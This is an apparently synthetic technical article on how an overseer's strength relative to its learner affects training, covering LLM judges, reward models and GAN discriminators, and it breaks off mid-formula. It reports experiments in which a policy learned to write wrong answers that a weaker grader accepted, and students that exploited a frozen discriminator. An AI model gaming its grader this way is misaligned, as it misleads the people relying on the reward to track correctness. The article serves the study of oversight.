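# How strong an overseer should be relative to the model it trains

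## What an overseer does in training and how its strength is measured

Developers often train one machine-learning model on the output of another, which may score the first model's answers, write example answers for it to imitate, or judge an argument about whether an answer is right. The model that supplies this signal is the *overseer*. The model in training is the *learner*, or the *policy* when it learns by reinforcement learning (trying things out and receiving rewards). The *strength gap* is the overseer's ability minus the learner's, so it is negative when the overseer is weaker. Whether a negative gap is acceptable matters in practice because the obvious choice to grade a company's next model is its current one.

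In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using grades from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model. The grader saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the weaker solver graded the stronger one. In the plain version of the set-up, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the larger model had learned to write wrong answers that the grader accepted (reward hacking).

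*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes a case where the grader is much larger than the policy. A 7-billion-parameter model grades a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school word problems. The concern is that a weak policy may fail a problem in every attempt. An accurate grader would then give every attempt the same low score, which provides no information about what to change. Wang's small policy finished training at the same accuracy it started with, 0.33. This is only weak evidence against strong graders, because the policy also showed no detectable gain in a control run that used the reference answers as reward.

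In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one landscape to describe both worries. Each point is a policy the learner could become, and its height is the *proxy reward*, the score the overseer gives. An inaccurate overseer creates hills where the *true reward*, the quality the score should track, has none. An overseer that gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write leaves the landscape flat, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. Flatness depends on both the overseer and what the particular policy tends to write, so it does not follow from the overseer's strength alone.

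### How the signal reaches the learner

In a generative adversarial network, the overseer is a *discriminator*, a network that distinguishes real samples from those made by a second network, the generator. Both networks are differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how each pixel of a generated image should change to look more real to the discriminator, and use that gradient to update the generator. Training therefore depends on this gradient as well as on the discriminator's accuracy, and the gradient can vanish even when the discriminator classifies samples correctly.

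Overseers of language models usually return a number rather than text. A *reward model* is a network trained on preference data to score an output. A *judge* is a language model that reads the output and returns a score or verdict. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times and use the share of favourable votes as the reward.

In the step-level variant in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model scores each reasoning step, and every token receives credit for the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. In a debate, a second player attacks the solution before the judge rules. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, if the solver receives a fraction *r* of the judge's votes, the attacker's reward is 1 − *r*.

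The remaining channel is imitation, in which the learner copies the overseer's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this with a strong student and a weak teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for the same setup, and in those bounds the teacher's errors and calibration are a main limit on the student.

*DeepSeekMath* describes imitation and reward training with one formula. Each update takes the direction that makes a token more probable, multiplies it by a coefficient, and averages the result over tokens. In imitation, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In reward training, the model writes the text itself and the score sets the coefficient. Imitation can therefore give a model an answer it would never have written, while reward training only reweights the model's own attempts.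 The paper's results fit this. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and improved its majority vote over many attempts, but it did not raise the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right.

### Learning from scores

Policy-gradient methods, which most of the reward-based experiments use, repeat a short loop:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
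2. The overseer scores each of them.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less probable.

Older methods estimate the average with a *critic*, a separate network that predicts future reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes it from the group of answers itself. For *G* answers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

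$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose a judge accepts two of eight answers. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if the judge rejects all eight, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, however many of the answers were wrong. The same happens if the judge accepts all eight.

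Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages just as large when scores are spread between 0.50 and 0.51 as when they are spread between 0 and 1. A judge that can hardly tell the answers apart therefore affects training as strongly as one that separates them clearly, and much of its effect may be noise. Some variants drop the division. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a variant that only subtracts the group average.

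Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The algorithm then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. An answer that the policy has made ten times as probable as the reference model does costs β × ln 10, or about 0.09 at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Earlier methods subtract the penalty from the reward; GRPO adds it to the loss.

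The penalty limits how far a policy can move towards an overseer's mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether to keep it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero, on the grounds that an anchor to the old model hinders the search for new ways of reasoning. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because the penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* tied the policy to the snapshot that had just produced the training samples, not to a frozen reference model. Wang's runs use no penalty, so the damage a given judge permits in them may not carry over to recipes that keep one.

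### Units of strength

*Parameter count* is the easiest measure of a model's strength to look up. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, also reflects how much data the model saw. Both measure what went into a model and are poor guides to how well it grades. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models wrote to olympiad-level problems, then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20B scored 75.2, where 50 is chance, and beat two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B (56.0) and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 (72.6). Letting gpt-oss-20B reason at length raised a related score from 59.7 to 70.9 without changing its parameters or training compute.

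*Solving accuracy* is the share of problems a model gets right by itself. *Judging accuracy* is how well it tells right outputs from wrong ones, and measuring it takes more than one number. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A judge that approves everything has a perfect true-positive rate but is useless. The weaker models in *Hard2Verify* failed in roughly this way, marking nearly every step correct. *Balanced accuracy*, the score quoted above for the three models, averages the true-positive rate with the share of wrong outputs rejected, so a judge that approves everything scores 50%. *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate, is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. It is 0.5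 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the cutoff the judge uses to accept answers.

Wang compares several units using measurements taken before training. All the policies are Qwen2.5 models, and the false-positive rates are for a threshold at which the judge accepts 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's parameters ÷ policy's | Policy's solving accuracy | Judge's AUC | False-positive rate |
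| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.702 | 0.547 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.677 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.61 | 0.873 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.33 | 0.844 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.762 | 0.450 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.33 | 0.829 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.33 | 0.885 | 0.161 |

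At a ratio of about 6.5, one judge lets through 27% of wrong answers and another 45%.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same 15 models as solvers and judges. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong solvers' errors are harder to detect because they carry an early mistake through consistently, while weak solvers contradict themselves. A judge's benchmark score can therefore overstate its accuracy in training if the benchmark's answers came from models weaker than the policy.

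*Elo* ratings, borrowed from chess, summarize each player's wins and losses in one number, and the difference between two ratings gives a predicted chance of winning. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. General Elo, taken from the public ranking Chatbot Arena, represents broad competence. Domain Elo comes from games in which one model tries to do something without another catching it. The paper models domain Elo as flat up to some level of general Elo, then rising along a straight line, then flat again once the game is mastered. A 200-point lead in general Elo therefore adds 200 times the slope of that line to domain Elo in the middle region, and adds nothing on either plateau.

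### Behind in solving, ahead in judging

In an invented example, a policy answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and the overseer would answer 50 correctly on its own. When grading the policy's answers, the overseer accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and rejects 32 of the 40 wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. When the policy grades its own answers, it accepts 57 of the right ones but rejects only 16 of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. The strength gap, overseer minus policy, is −10 points in solving and +17.5 in judging. Of the answers the overseer accepts, 87% are right, compared with 60% of all the answers, so its verdicts are informative even though it solves fewer problems than the policy.

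Such cases are possible because checking can be easier than producing. To solve a problem by deduction, a solver has to find a whole chain of valid steps, while a checker only has to test the steps in a chain it is given. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this computational asymmetry from a factual one, such as recognising a name one could not recall, and an aesthetic one, such as preferring prose one could not write. To study the factual kind, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them, and for a while the models verified facts at well above chance while their accuracy at stating them was near zero. However, after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, models stated the new version but confirmed both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward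 Model?* (2025) reports a starker gap, in which a model with a billion parameters told correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every node of a graph once) but could not produce a single correct one.

Pandit and colleagues report a similar result in olympiad mathematics, where three leading models judged a larger share of their own steps accurately than they had written correctly. This comparison favors judging more than it appears to. A model that labels every step correct, without checking any of them, agrees with the human markers on exactly the steps it got right, so its judging accuracy equals its share of correct steps.

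Models that solve problems better usually judge answers better too, which counts against the asymmetry. This is partly because they often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to work out their own answer and compare. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer, their own working contained a mistake. In *S2J* (2025), Sun, Yu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, and judging accuracy rose to about 95% for strong and weak models alike. But when asked to pick the better of two responses, the models in *S2J* chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a model's answers improve once it filters them by its own verdicts, and found that larger models did not always gain more. On grade-school problems, with one style of verdict,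 the gain for Qwen-1.5 models was 7.5% at 7 billion parameters, −6.1% at 14 billion and 4.6% at 72 billion.

The sign of a gap therefore means little unless we know what the gap measures. Wang's smallest judge, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.39 times its policy's parameters and solves slightly fewer of the 200 test problems, 58.5% against 61%. Wang did not measure how well the policy judges, but Qwen3-0.6B judges slightly better than the policy's closest stand-in, its sibling the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge, with an AUC of 0.702 against 0.677. Wang's "capability gap" subtracts the policy's solving accuracy from the judge's AUC, both on a log-odds scale. It is about +0.4 for Qwen3-0.6B and its policy, but it compares two different skills. The sign can also change during a run. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was the smaller model throughout, yet it began slightly ahead in solving and was about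 6 points behind when the plainly graded policy reached its peak of 72.6%.

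## Discriminators that are too accurate or too small in generative adversarial networks

The worry that an overseer can be too strong for its learner has its clearest mathematical form in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator *G* turns a vector of random numbers *z* into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator *D* reads a sample *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that *x* is real. Training adjusts *D* to raise the following quantity and *G* to lower it:

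$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The algorithm alternates *k* updates of the discriminator with one update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used *k* = 1, the cheapest setting.

For a fixed generator, one can find the best discriminator separately at each point. If real samples have density $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ there and generated ones $p_g(x)$, the point contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to *V*. Setting the derivative with respect to *D(x)* to zero gives

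$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

*D\** is 0.75 where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, and 0.5 where the two are equally dense. Substituting *D\** into *V* gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap.

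In theory, the discriminator should be as strong as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update. The proof assumes that each update changes the generator's distribution directly, whereas real training changes the network's weights. Their paper also warns that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can map many values of its noise input *z* to the same output.

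### Perfect discriminators and vanishing gradients

Researchers who trained the discriminator for longer found that the generator's updates got worse. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why, starting from the shape of the data. In an example from *From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019), a generator makes a 4,096-pixel image from 100 random numbers, so its outputs can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space of images. Real images probably lie on a low-dimensional surface too, since most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything.

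Two such sheets almost never coincide over a whole region, just as two curves drawn at random in a room rarely share a segment. They may cross, but the crossing has zero probability under either distribution. A discriminator therefore exists that outputs 1 for almost every real image and 0 for almost every generated one. This is true however close the sheets are, so the existence of a perfect discriminator does not show that the generated images are bad.

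The generator learns from the discriminator's slope, and a perfect discriminator is flat around almost every generated image. Arjovsky and Bottou turned this into a bound. Let ε be the distance between the actual discriminator *D* and the perfect one, counting differences in slope as well as in value. Let *M* limit how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters θ, as a root mean square over *z*. Then

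$$\left\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(g_\theta(z)))]\right\|_2 < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The gradient is below about 0.11*M* at ε = 0.1 and about 0.001*M* at ε = 0.001. Because ε also depends on the discriminator's slope, high classification accuracy alone does not make the bound small.

To check the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached full accuracy even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples looked good, and sometimes did so in fewer than 50 iterations. Within 4,000 iterations, the norm of the generator's gradient fell by up to five orders of magnitude. This test is harsher than ordinary training, in which the generator is also updated after every discriminator update or every few. The drop in gradient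 somewhat overstates how much learning slows, since optimisers such as Adam, which DCGANs normally use, rescale small gradients.

*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) traces the problem to the finite sets of images on which GANs train. A generated image almost never matches a training image exactly, so a discriminator with enough capacity can separate the two sets by memorising them, even if the generator has already learned the right distribution. Its accuracy on the training samples is then a poor measure of how well it judges images.

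### The non-saturating loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed the flat gradient early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects poor samples. They proposed training the generator to maximise log *D(G(z))* instead of minimising log(1 − *D(G(z))*). If *D* is a sigmoid of some raw score, the gradient with respect to that score has size *D* under the original loss and 1 − *D* under the replacement. For a sample that the discriminator rates 0.001, the replacement raises the size of the gradient from 0.001 to 0.999. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) notes that the experiments in the original paper used this *non-saturating* loss, so the paper's theory did not cover the game used in its experiments.

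The replacement loss also has problems. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, when the discriminator is optimal and the densities overlap, the gradient of this loss is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$. Because the JSD term is subtracted, part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term penalizes the generator heavily for unrealistic images but very little for leaving out whole kinds of real image.

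When the discriminator is nearly perfect, the gradient also becomes erratic, because it is the ratio of two tiny, noisy numbers, the slope of *D* and its value. If the errors in the two are independent Gaussian noise, each coordinate of the gradient follows a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so they repeated the frozen-generator experiment with the new loss. The gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the discriminator trained, except when the DCGAN had already converged. In all cases, applying these updates made the samples visibly worse.

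### Two separated points

A one-dimensional example shows both failures. Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs θ = 4. The perfect discriminator has *D*(0) = 1 and *D*(4) = 0, so *V* = 0 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. Changing θ to 3 or to 0.01 leaves both *V* and the divergence the same, so neither indicates which direction to move θ.

A discriminator partway through training still has some slope. One example is $D(x) = \sigma(s(2-x))$, where σ is the sigmoid function and *s* sets how sharply the discriminator switches from "real" to "generated" at the midpoint. Training keeps raising *s* because a sharper switch always improves the discriminator's score.

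| Sharpness *s* | *D*(4) | Gradient in θ, original loss | Gradient in θ, non-saturating loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0074 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 0.00023 | 5.00 |

All the gradients are positive, so gradient descent moves θ down towards 0, as it should. As the discriminator gets more confident, the gradient of the original loss vanishes, while that of the non-saturating loss keeps growing. Yet every discriminator in the table classifies both points correctly, so they are equally strong when measured by accuracy.

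The *Wasserstein distance*, by contrast, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is probability mass times the distance it moves. Moving all the mass from 4 to 0 takes 4 units of work, and moving it from 0.01 to 0 takes 0.01. The distance here is |θ|, so its gradient has size 1 until the generator reaches the target.

### Training the discriminator to its optimum

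In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou built a training method on this distance. Computing the cheapest transport plan directly is impractical for images, so they used an equivalent form:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)].$$

The condition $\|f\|_L\le 1$ means that *f* is 1-Lipschitz, so its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. The discriminator serves as *f*. It returns an unbounded score instead of a probability, and it is trained to widen the difference between its average scores on real and generated samples.

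In the two-point example, the best *f* falls by one unit for each unit of distance from 0 to 4. A half-trained discriminator might have a slope of 0.3 and give the generator a gradient of the same size. More training raises the slope to its maximum of 1. Training the discriminator further therefore improves the signal here until the discriminator reaches its optimum, whereas under the original loss it eventually destroys the signal.

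Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training the discriminator to its optimum, and their algorithm gives it five updates for each generator update. When they trained both kinds of discriminator fully on two separated bell curves, the ordinary one's output went flat and the Wasserstein one's became close to a straight line. They then trained three generators on photographs of bedrooms. One of these, a convolutional generator with fewer filters and no batch normalisation, failed under the standard GAN loss but still produced images under the Wasserstein loss. They conclude that the capacities of the two networks no longer have to be balanced. The evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because it comes from one dataset and the reader has to compare the samples by eye. They also report that training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or with a momentum-based optimiser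 on the discriminator.

Weng describes standard GAN training as a dilemma in which a bad discriminator gives inaccurate feedback and a very good one gives almost none. Goodfellow had already argued against weakening the discriminator in response. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), he argued that a GAN works by estimating the ratio of real to generated density, and that this estimate is correct only when the discriminator is optimal. If the generator's gradient vanishes, he recommends using a loss whose gradient does not vanish. If the gradient becomes too large because the discriminator is overconfident, he suggests training the discriminator towards 0.9 instead of 1 on real samples.

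The Wasserstein results mostly support this view, since the discriminator can train to its optimum and still give useful gradients. However, the Lipschitz condition itself restricts the discriminator. It prevents the discriminator from separating nearby points with extreme confidence, which is what made the original discriminator useless to the generator. The results therefore show only that more training helps within a class of functions with limited slope. Within that class, the main danger is a discriminator that is too weak. *Summable Reparameterizations of Wasserstein Critics in the One-Dimensional Setting* (2017) warns that a Wasserstein discriminator that falls short of its optimum can lead the generator to diverge or collapse.

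### Discriminators that are too small

A generator wins when the discriminator can do no better than guess. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that a win guarantees that the generated distribution matches the real one if the discriminator is unlimited, but not if it has *p* parameters.

Draw *m* real images at random, and suppose the generator produces only those images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no discriminator in the class can separate this distribution from the real one by more than ε once

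$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here *c* is a constant, and Δ bounds the function that the loss applies to the discriminator's output. *L* limits how quickly the discriminator changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how quickly that function changes with its input. Ignoring the logarithm, the number of images needed is proportional to *p* and quadruples when ε is halved.

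The proof is a counting argument. Any one discriminator has nearly the same average output on a large random sample as on the whole distribution. A class with *p* parameters contains a limited number of effectively different discriminators, so with a large enough sample this holds for all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because its capacity sets the limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a small measured distance may mean either a close match or a discriminator too weak to detect the difference.

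The theorem shows that a generator could produce little variety without the discriminator detecting it, but not whether trained generators do. Arora and Zhang tested this in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) using the birthday paradox. If a batch of *s* images contains a near-duplicate about half the time, the generator has roughly *s*² distinct outputs. A DCGAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs produced duplicates in batches of about 400, which suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely match training photographs, so memorisation does not explain them.

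Arora and Zhang then varied the width of the discriminator's layers from 16 to 128 and kept everything else the same. The discriminator's size grows with the square of the width, so the largest was about 64 times the size of the smallest. The variety of the faces rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off, possibly because further gains needed more depth. They call this "a crude first test", and it relies on people spotting duplicates by eye. Still, it is direct evidence that a larger overseer can produce a better learner without changing the learner's size.

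The Wasserstein loss does not remove the capacity problem. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training the discriminator to its optimum makes collapse impossible, and they saw no collapse in their experiments. But their argument assumes that the discriminator is the best of all 1-Lipschitz functions, and a real discriminator can only be as good as the best function its network can express. Arora and colleagues' theorem also covers Wasserstein discriminators of limited size.

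An unlimited discriminator would have a different problem, because it would measure a large distance even when the generator is perfect. Arora and colleagues consider two separate samples from the same bell-shaped distribution in a high-dimensional space. The true distance is zero, but the Wasserstein distance between the samples exceeds 1 unless they are impossibly large. For discriminators with *p* parameters, a sample of the size in the inequality above is enough to bring the measured distance within ε of the true one. The same inequality therefore gives both the sample size at which a discriminator's measurements become reliable and the number of images that is enough to fool it. On this account, the number of real samples limits how large a discriminator can usefully be, whatever the strength of the generator, because the generator's size does not appear in the inequality.

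### Constraints, capacity and update rates

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a discriminator informative. Arjovsky and colleagues enforce the Lipschitz condition by clipping each of the discriminator's weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide range makes the discriminator slow to reach its optimum, and a narrow one can bring back vanishing gradients in a deep network. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) describes the penalty as acting on the discriminator's slope along straight lines between real and generated samples.

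Other methods restrict the discriminator's weights or the information it can use. *Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the layer cannot stretch the difference between two inputs. The *variational discriminator bottleneck* limits how much information about a sample reaches the discriminator's final decision, so that real and generated samples don't become trivially easy to tell apart.

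Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, and Sinn and Rawat developed the idea further. In the two-point example, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 to both points makes the two distributions overlap. The best possible discriminator is then exactly the one with *s* = 1 in the table, and further training cannot make it sharper. The noise makes the discriminator's task harder without changing its capacity.

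Changing the update rates has given less consistent results. Goodfellow argues that the discriminator should be optimal, which suggests several discriminator updates per generator update, but he reports that this usually brings no clear improvement under the standard loss. In their survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) found that slowing the discriminator down by giving the generator extra updates helps only to a limited extent and often causes other instabilities.

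Goodfellow notes that practitioners usually make the discriminator deeper than the generator. He is unsure whether estimating the density ratio requires the extra depth or whether generators fail to use extra capacity. Arora and colleagues enlarged both networks of a DCGAN fivefold, and its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, rose only from 7.16 to 7.34. Five generators and five discriminators of the original size reached 7.72 with roughly the same total number of parameters. Because both networks grew, the comparison can't separate the discriminator's contribution from the generator's, but it suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to how much the score improves.

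### Language models trained against a discriminator

Chi, Wu and colleagues applied the adversarial game to language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They wanted smaller open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary OpenAI model, using only its text because they had no access to its internal probabilities. The student model is the generator, and the discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt. The student then learns by GRPO, with the discriminator's score as its reward.

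The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer for the score, so the two have almost the same number of parameters. Both networks warm up for one epoch before adversarial training. The student learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers, while the discriminator learns to distinguish those answers from the student's. Chi and colleagues removed each part of the warm-up in turn for a student with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o produced the scores below by comparing the student's answers with its own.

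| Training of the 7B student | Chat test set | Other test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial training, full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop in performance without student warm-up to a discriminator that could easily tell the two models' answers apart early on, which fits the usual account of overpowering discriminators in GANs. But skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt the student more, leaving it below plain imitation on both measures. In this experiment, then, an overseer that was too weak at the start did more harm than one that was too strong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of strength, because skipping the student's warm-up also removes an epoch of training on good answers. The differences are also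 small, and the researchers picked each run's checkpoint partly by its GPT-4o score.

The choice of loss mattered about as much as the warm-up. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 on the chat test set when its discriminator was trained on pairs of answers, compared with 47.9 when the discriminator was trained with a cross-entropy loss and 47.5 when the student was trained by imitation. The discriminator also had to keep training alongside the student, because students began to exploit a frozen one after about 300 steps.

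Later work has not settled on one way to balance the two networks. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which student answers it trains against, and adds persistent comparisons with student answers to steady that reward. The strength of such a discriminator therefore depends on its training examples as well as its size. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot-control policies, drops the discriminator's separate warm-up. Its student starts from a different set of demonstrations and need not resemble the teacher at first, so the discriminator should easily tell them apart early in the run, and this is not by itself a sign of failure.

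### From slopes to scores

Most overseers of language models have a different job from a GAN's discriminator, which can only guess which samples are real once the GAN has succeeded. A judge of mathematics answers is useless if it can only guess. The capacity result applies naturally to a discriminator that compares a student's answers with a teacher's, because the student is supposed to reproduce the teacher's whole range. Scoring single answers doesn't require that range, so a policy can earn full reward by repeating one acceptable answer to each question.

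The vanishing-gradient theorem carries over least well, because it assumes that the generator can use the discriminator's gradient. Text consists of separate words, which can't be changed by small amounts to follow a gradient. Goodfellow's tutorial lists policy gradients among the possible ways around this, and Chi and colleagues use a policy gradient method in which the student receives only the discriminator's scores.

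Suppose a nearly certain discriminator gives two of the student's answers probabilities of 0.00005 and 0.00004 of coming from the teacher. The student's update would be almost zero if it were computed by differentiating through the original GAN loss. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so if the group contains only these two answers, their advantages are +1 and −1. A discriminator that rejects everything the student writes can therefore still train it, provided its scores vary and rank better answers higher.

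## When a reward gives a policy too little to learn from

The gradient can also vanish for a policy that learns from scores. This happens in the flat landscapes that Razin and colleagues describe, where the overseer gives nearly the same score to all the policy's likely answers.

### Why the gradient vanishes

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ and $V$ the policy's average reward. The policy gradient is

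$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Each answer's weight in the update is the distance of its reward from *V*. When the likely answers all score close to *V*, their weights are close to zero. A rare answer may score much higher, but it counts in proportion to its probability and so adds little. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the total:

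$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\|^2}.$$

The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own answers. The second does not involve the reward at all.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) identified this obstacle in language-model training and proved a similar result for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older policy-gradient algorithm. The obstacle remains with the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose answers all get similar scores still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts.

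### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues distinguish two properties of a reward model. Its *accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward. Its *reward variance* is the variance of its scores over the answers that a given policy writes to a given prompt. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, which doesn't affect accuracy as long as their order stays the same.

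Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A reward model that scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only about 0.00007. A second reward model that scores them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly, but its reward variance is about 0.107, which is 1,600 times as large.

The first theorem in the paper gives a minimum training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least

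$$\Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\big]^{-1/3}\Big),$$

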